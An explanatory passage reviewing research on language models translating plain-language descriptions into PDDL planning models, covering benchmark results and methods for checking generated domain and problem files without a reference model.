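In *ALPSBench*, language models given only an action's name and parameters did about as well as those also given the one-line summary. They seem to rely heavily on what such actions usually do. This helps when a truck works in the ordinary way, but it could produce the wrong domain model for a depot with unusual rules.

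Newer results are better, but on an easier test. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes both the domain and the problem file. The agent decides what to do at each step and can call a parser, a planner and a second language model that judges the plan. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, it produced plans that worked in the reference environment for 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6%. Its plans failed for nine of the remaining problems, and the other two had no plan.

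Laule and colleagues tested only one plan per problem and only in one direction, so a model that is too strict can pass if it still permits one good plan. They also used another language model to convert each plan to the reference environment's action names. In a separate test on correct plans, 98.1% worked after conversion. Three of the four test domains are well known, but memorisation can't explain the whole result, because the agent also solved 28 of 30 problems in the fourth, a new domain about moving rings between pegs.

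### Planetarium and problem files

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe AI agents, because on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The lower figure is GPT-4o's score in *Planetarium* (2024), where 94.4% of the model's translations looked correct.

Planetarium supplies the domain file, and the language model writes only the problem file, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of action models. The three domains covered are stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. An error in the problem file can still make a plan fail, because the guarantee also depends on the initial state and the goal.

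A newer result is not much higher. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, wrote a correct problem file for 26.7% of the Planetarium problems, or 41.7% if it first saw an example from the same domain. Rosa and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and reported the same general pattern, in which automatic checks often accept a file but agreement with the reference varies more.

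The wording of the descriptions also matters. On another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.2% without an example on versions of the same three domains, with descriptions that use templates to restate the PDDL facts in English. A percentage for "translation into PDDL" is therefore hard to interpret without the text the model translated.

Training on such templates also helps. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problem files from 13 domains. The share of test problems whose plans closely agreed with the reference plans rose from 10.9% to 80.1%. The test descriptions came from the same templates as the training data, so a description in a depot manager's own words could be harder for the model.

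### Planning in a given model

Language models do much better when someone gives them a finished PDDL model and asks for a plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new problems in eight competition domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while GPT-3.5 solved none. The best specialised planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

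When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It often recognised four of the domains from their structure, but in the other four it solved nearly as many problems as before. The language models used far more computing power than the planners, which often needed only seconds on one processor core.

VAL checked every plan in this experiment. If a language model proposes a wrong plan, the validator rejects it, and the user loses only time and money. No such validator exists for a translation of the manager's text, because the text has no formal meaning to check the translation against.

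Planning ability still varies widely between models and tasks. Jiang and colleagues also had language models write plans without using a planner. Claude 4.6 solved 97.9% of the problems in a travel domain but 56.1% in a delivery domain. GPT-5.2 solved 42.3% of the delivery problems.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave language models tasks described in prose and checked their plans against a hidden PDDL model. The best combination of language model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When the language models had to act step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The language models recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. One of the four language models was small and older, so these results are not the limits of current systems. The researchers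 could check the plans only because they already had a correct PDDL model.

### Checking without a reference model

A new depot has no reference model. The easiest substitute is another language model that compares the generated file with the text, but the evidence that this works is poor. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of their checker's decisions by hand and agreed with 13. The checker had wrongly accepted three of 12 files and wrongly rejected eight of another 12. In a test by Tantakoun and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested changes to 81% of the actions that a smaller Gemini model had written. The precondition score then dropped from 65.9 to 55.2. The reviewing models often recommended removing necessary predicates.

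Judging a plan may be easier than judging a PDDL file. The checker in PDDLCoder receives the text and the plan, but not the PDDL. In the ring domain, it can detect when a plan moves a ring out from under another. Without the checker, the agent solved 73 of the 106 problems instead of 95, and 12 of the 30 ring problems instead of 28. But the benefit depends on the language model. With Gemma 4 31B as both agent and checker, 31 of the 106 final plans were still wrong.

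*Independent translations* are another substitute. Two language models, or two people, translate the same text separately, and a program runs the two-way check on the results. If a plan works in only one translation, the depot manager can say whether it would work at the depot without having to read either PDDL file.

None of the studies above measured how many errors this comparison finds. It works best for accidental errors. If each translator has a 30% chance of overlooking a rule and the errors are independent, both overlook it only 9% of the time. But if the text never mentions that the gate closes, both will probably leave it out and agree on the same wrong model. In *ALPSBench*, the most common fault across nine language models was a domain model that was too permissive, so such shared omissions are likely.

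Generating several versions also isn't enough without a good way to choose between them. Laule and colleagues adapted an earlier method, VML_PDDL, which generates several domain files and keeps the one that a language model scores highest. Their adaptation solved 37 of the 106 problems.

*Test plans from experts* can replace both halves of the two-way check. Experts write plans that they know will work, and the generated model must accept them. They also identify which of the generated model's plans would fail. In the example where the generated model wrongly limits the truck to one package, a single working plan chosen at random from the six would miss the error one time in three. Two different plans would both miss it one time in 15.

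The strongest evidence on test plans comes from the repair experiments described earlier, in which the repaired models passed every test plan but still contained more than half of the planted errors on average. A planner generated those plans by looking for differences from the correct model, which an expert at a new depot can't do. But an expert does know which situations are unusual, and can write plans for a closed road or a full truck. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) combined automated checks by VAL and a planner with human expert review to assess GPT-4o's simplifications of existing domains. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a parameter, but more when it had to merge a sequence of actions into one.

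The last substitute is a *paraphrase back* into ordinary language, which the depot manager can compare with the original text. Rosa and colleagues suggest it for future work, so they have no results. Evidence on the accuracy of such paraphrases is mixed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn their PDDL files into prose, but they checked every description by hand. *ALPSBench* reports that earlier descriptions by language models often misinterpreted variable names or the rules of the domain.

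A fluent paraphrase can also hide an error. If the road precondition in `drive` is reversed, a language model may still write that the truck needs a road to its destination, because that is what the names suggest. A template translates each line mechanically, so the manager reads "To drive from X to Y, there must be a road from Y to X" and can see that it is backwards.

The template should also list the fluents that each action leaves unchanged, because otherwise nothing in the paraphrase would point to a missing effect. If the file has a fluent for the gate but the language model omitted the effect that driving closes it, the manager would then read "Driving does not change whether the gate is open."
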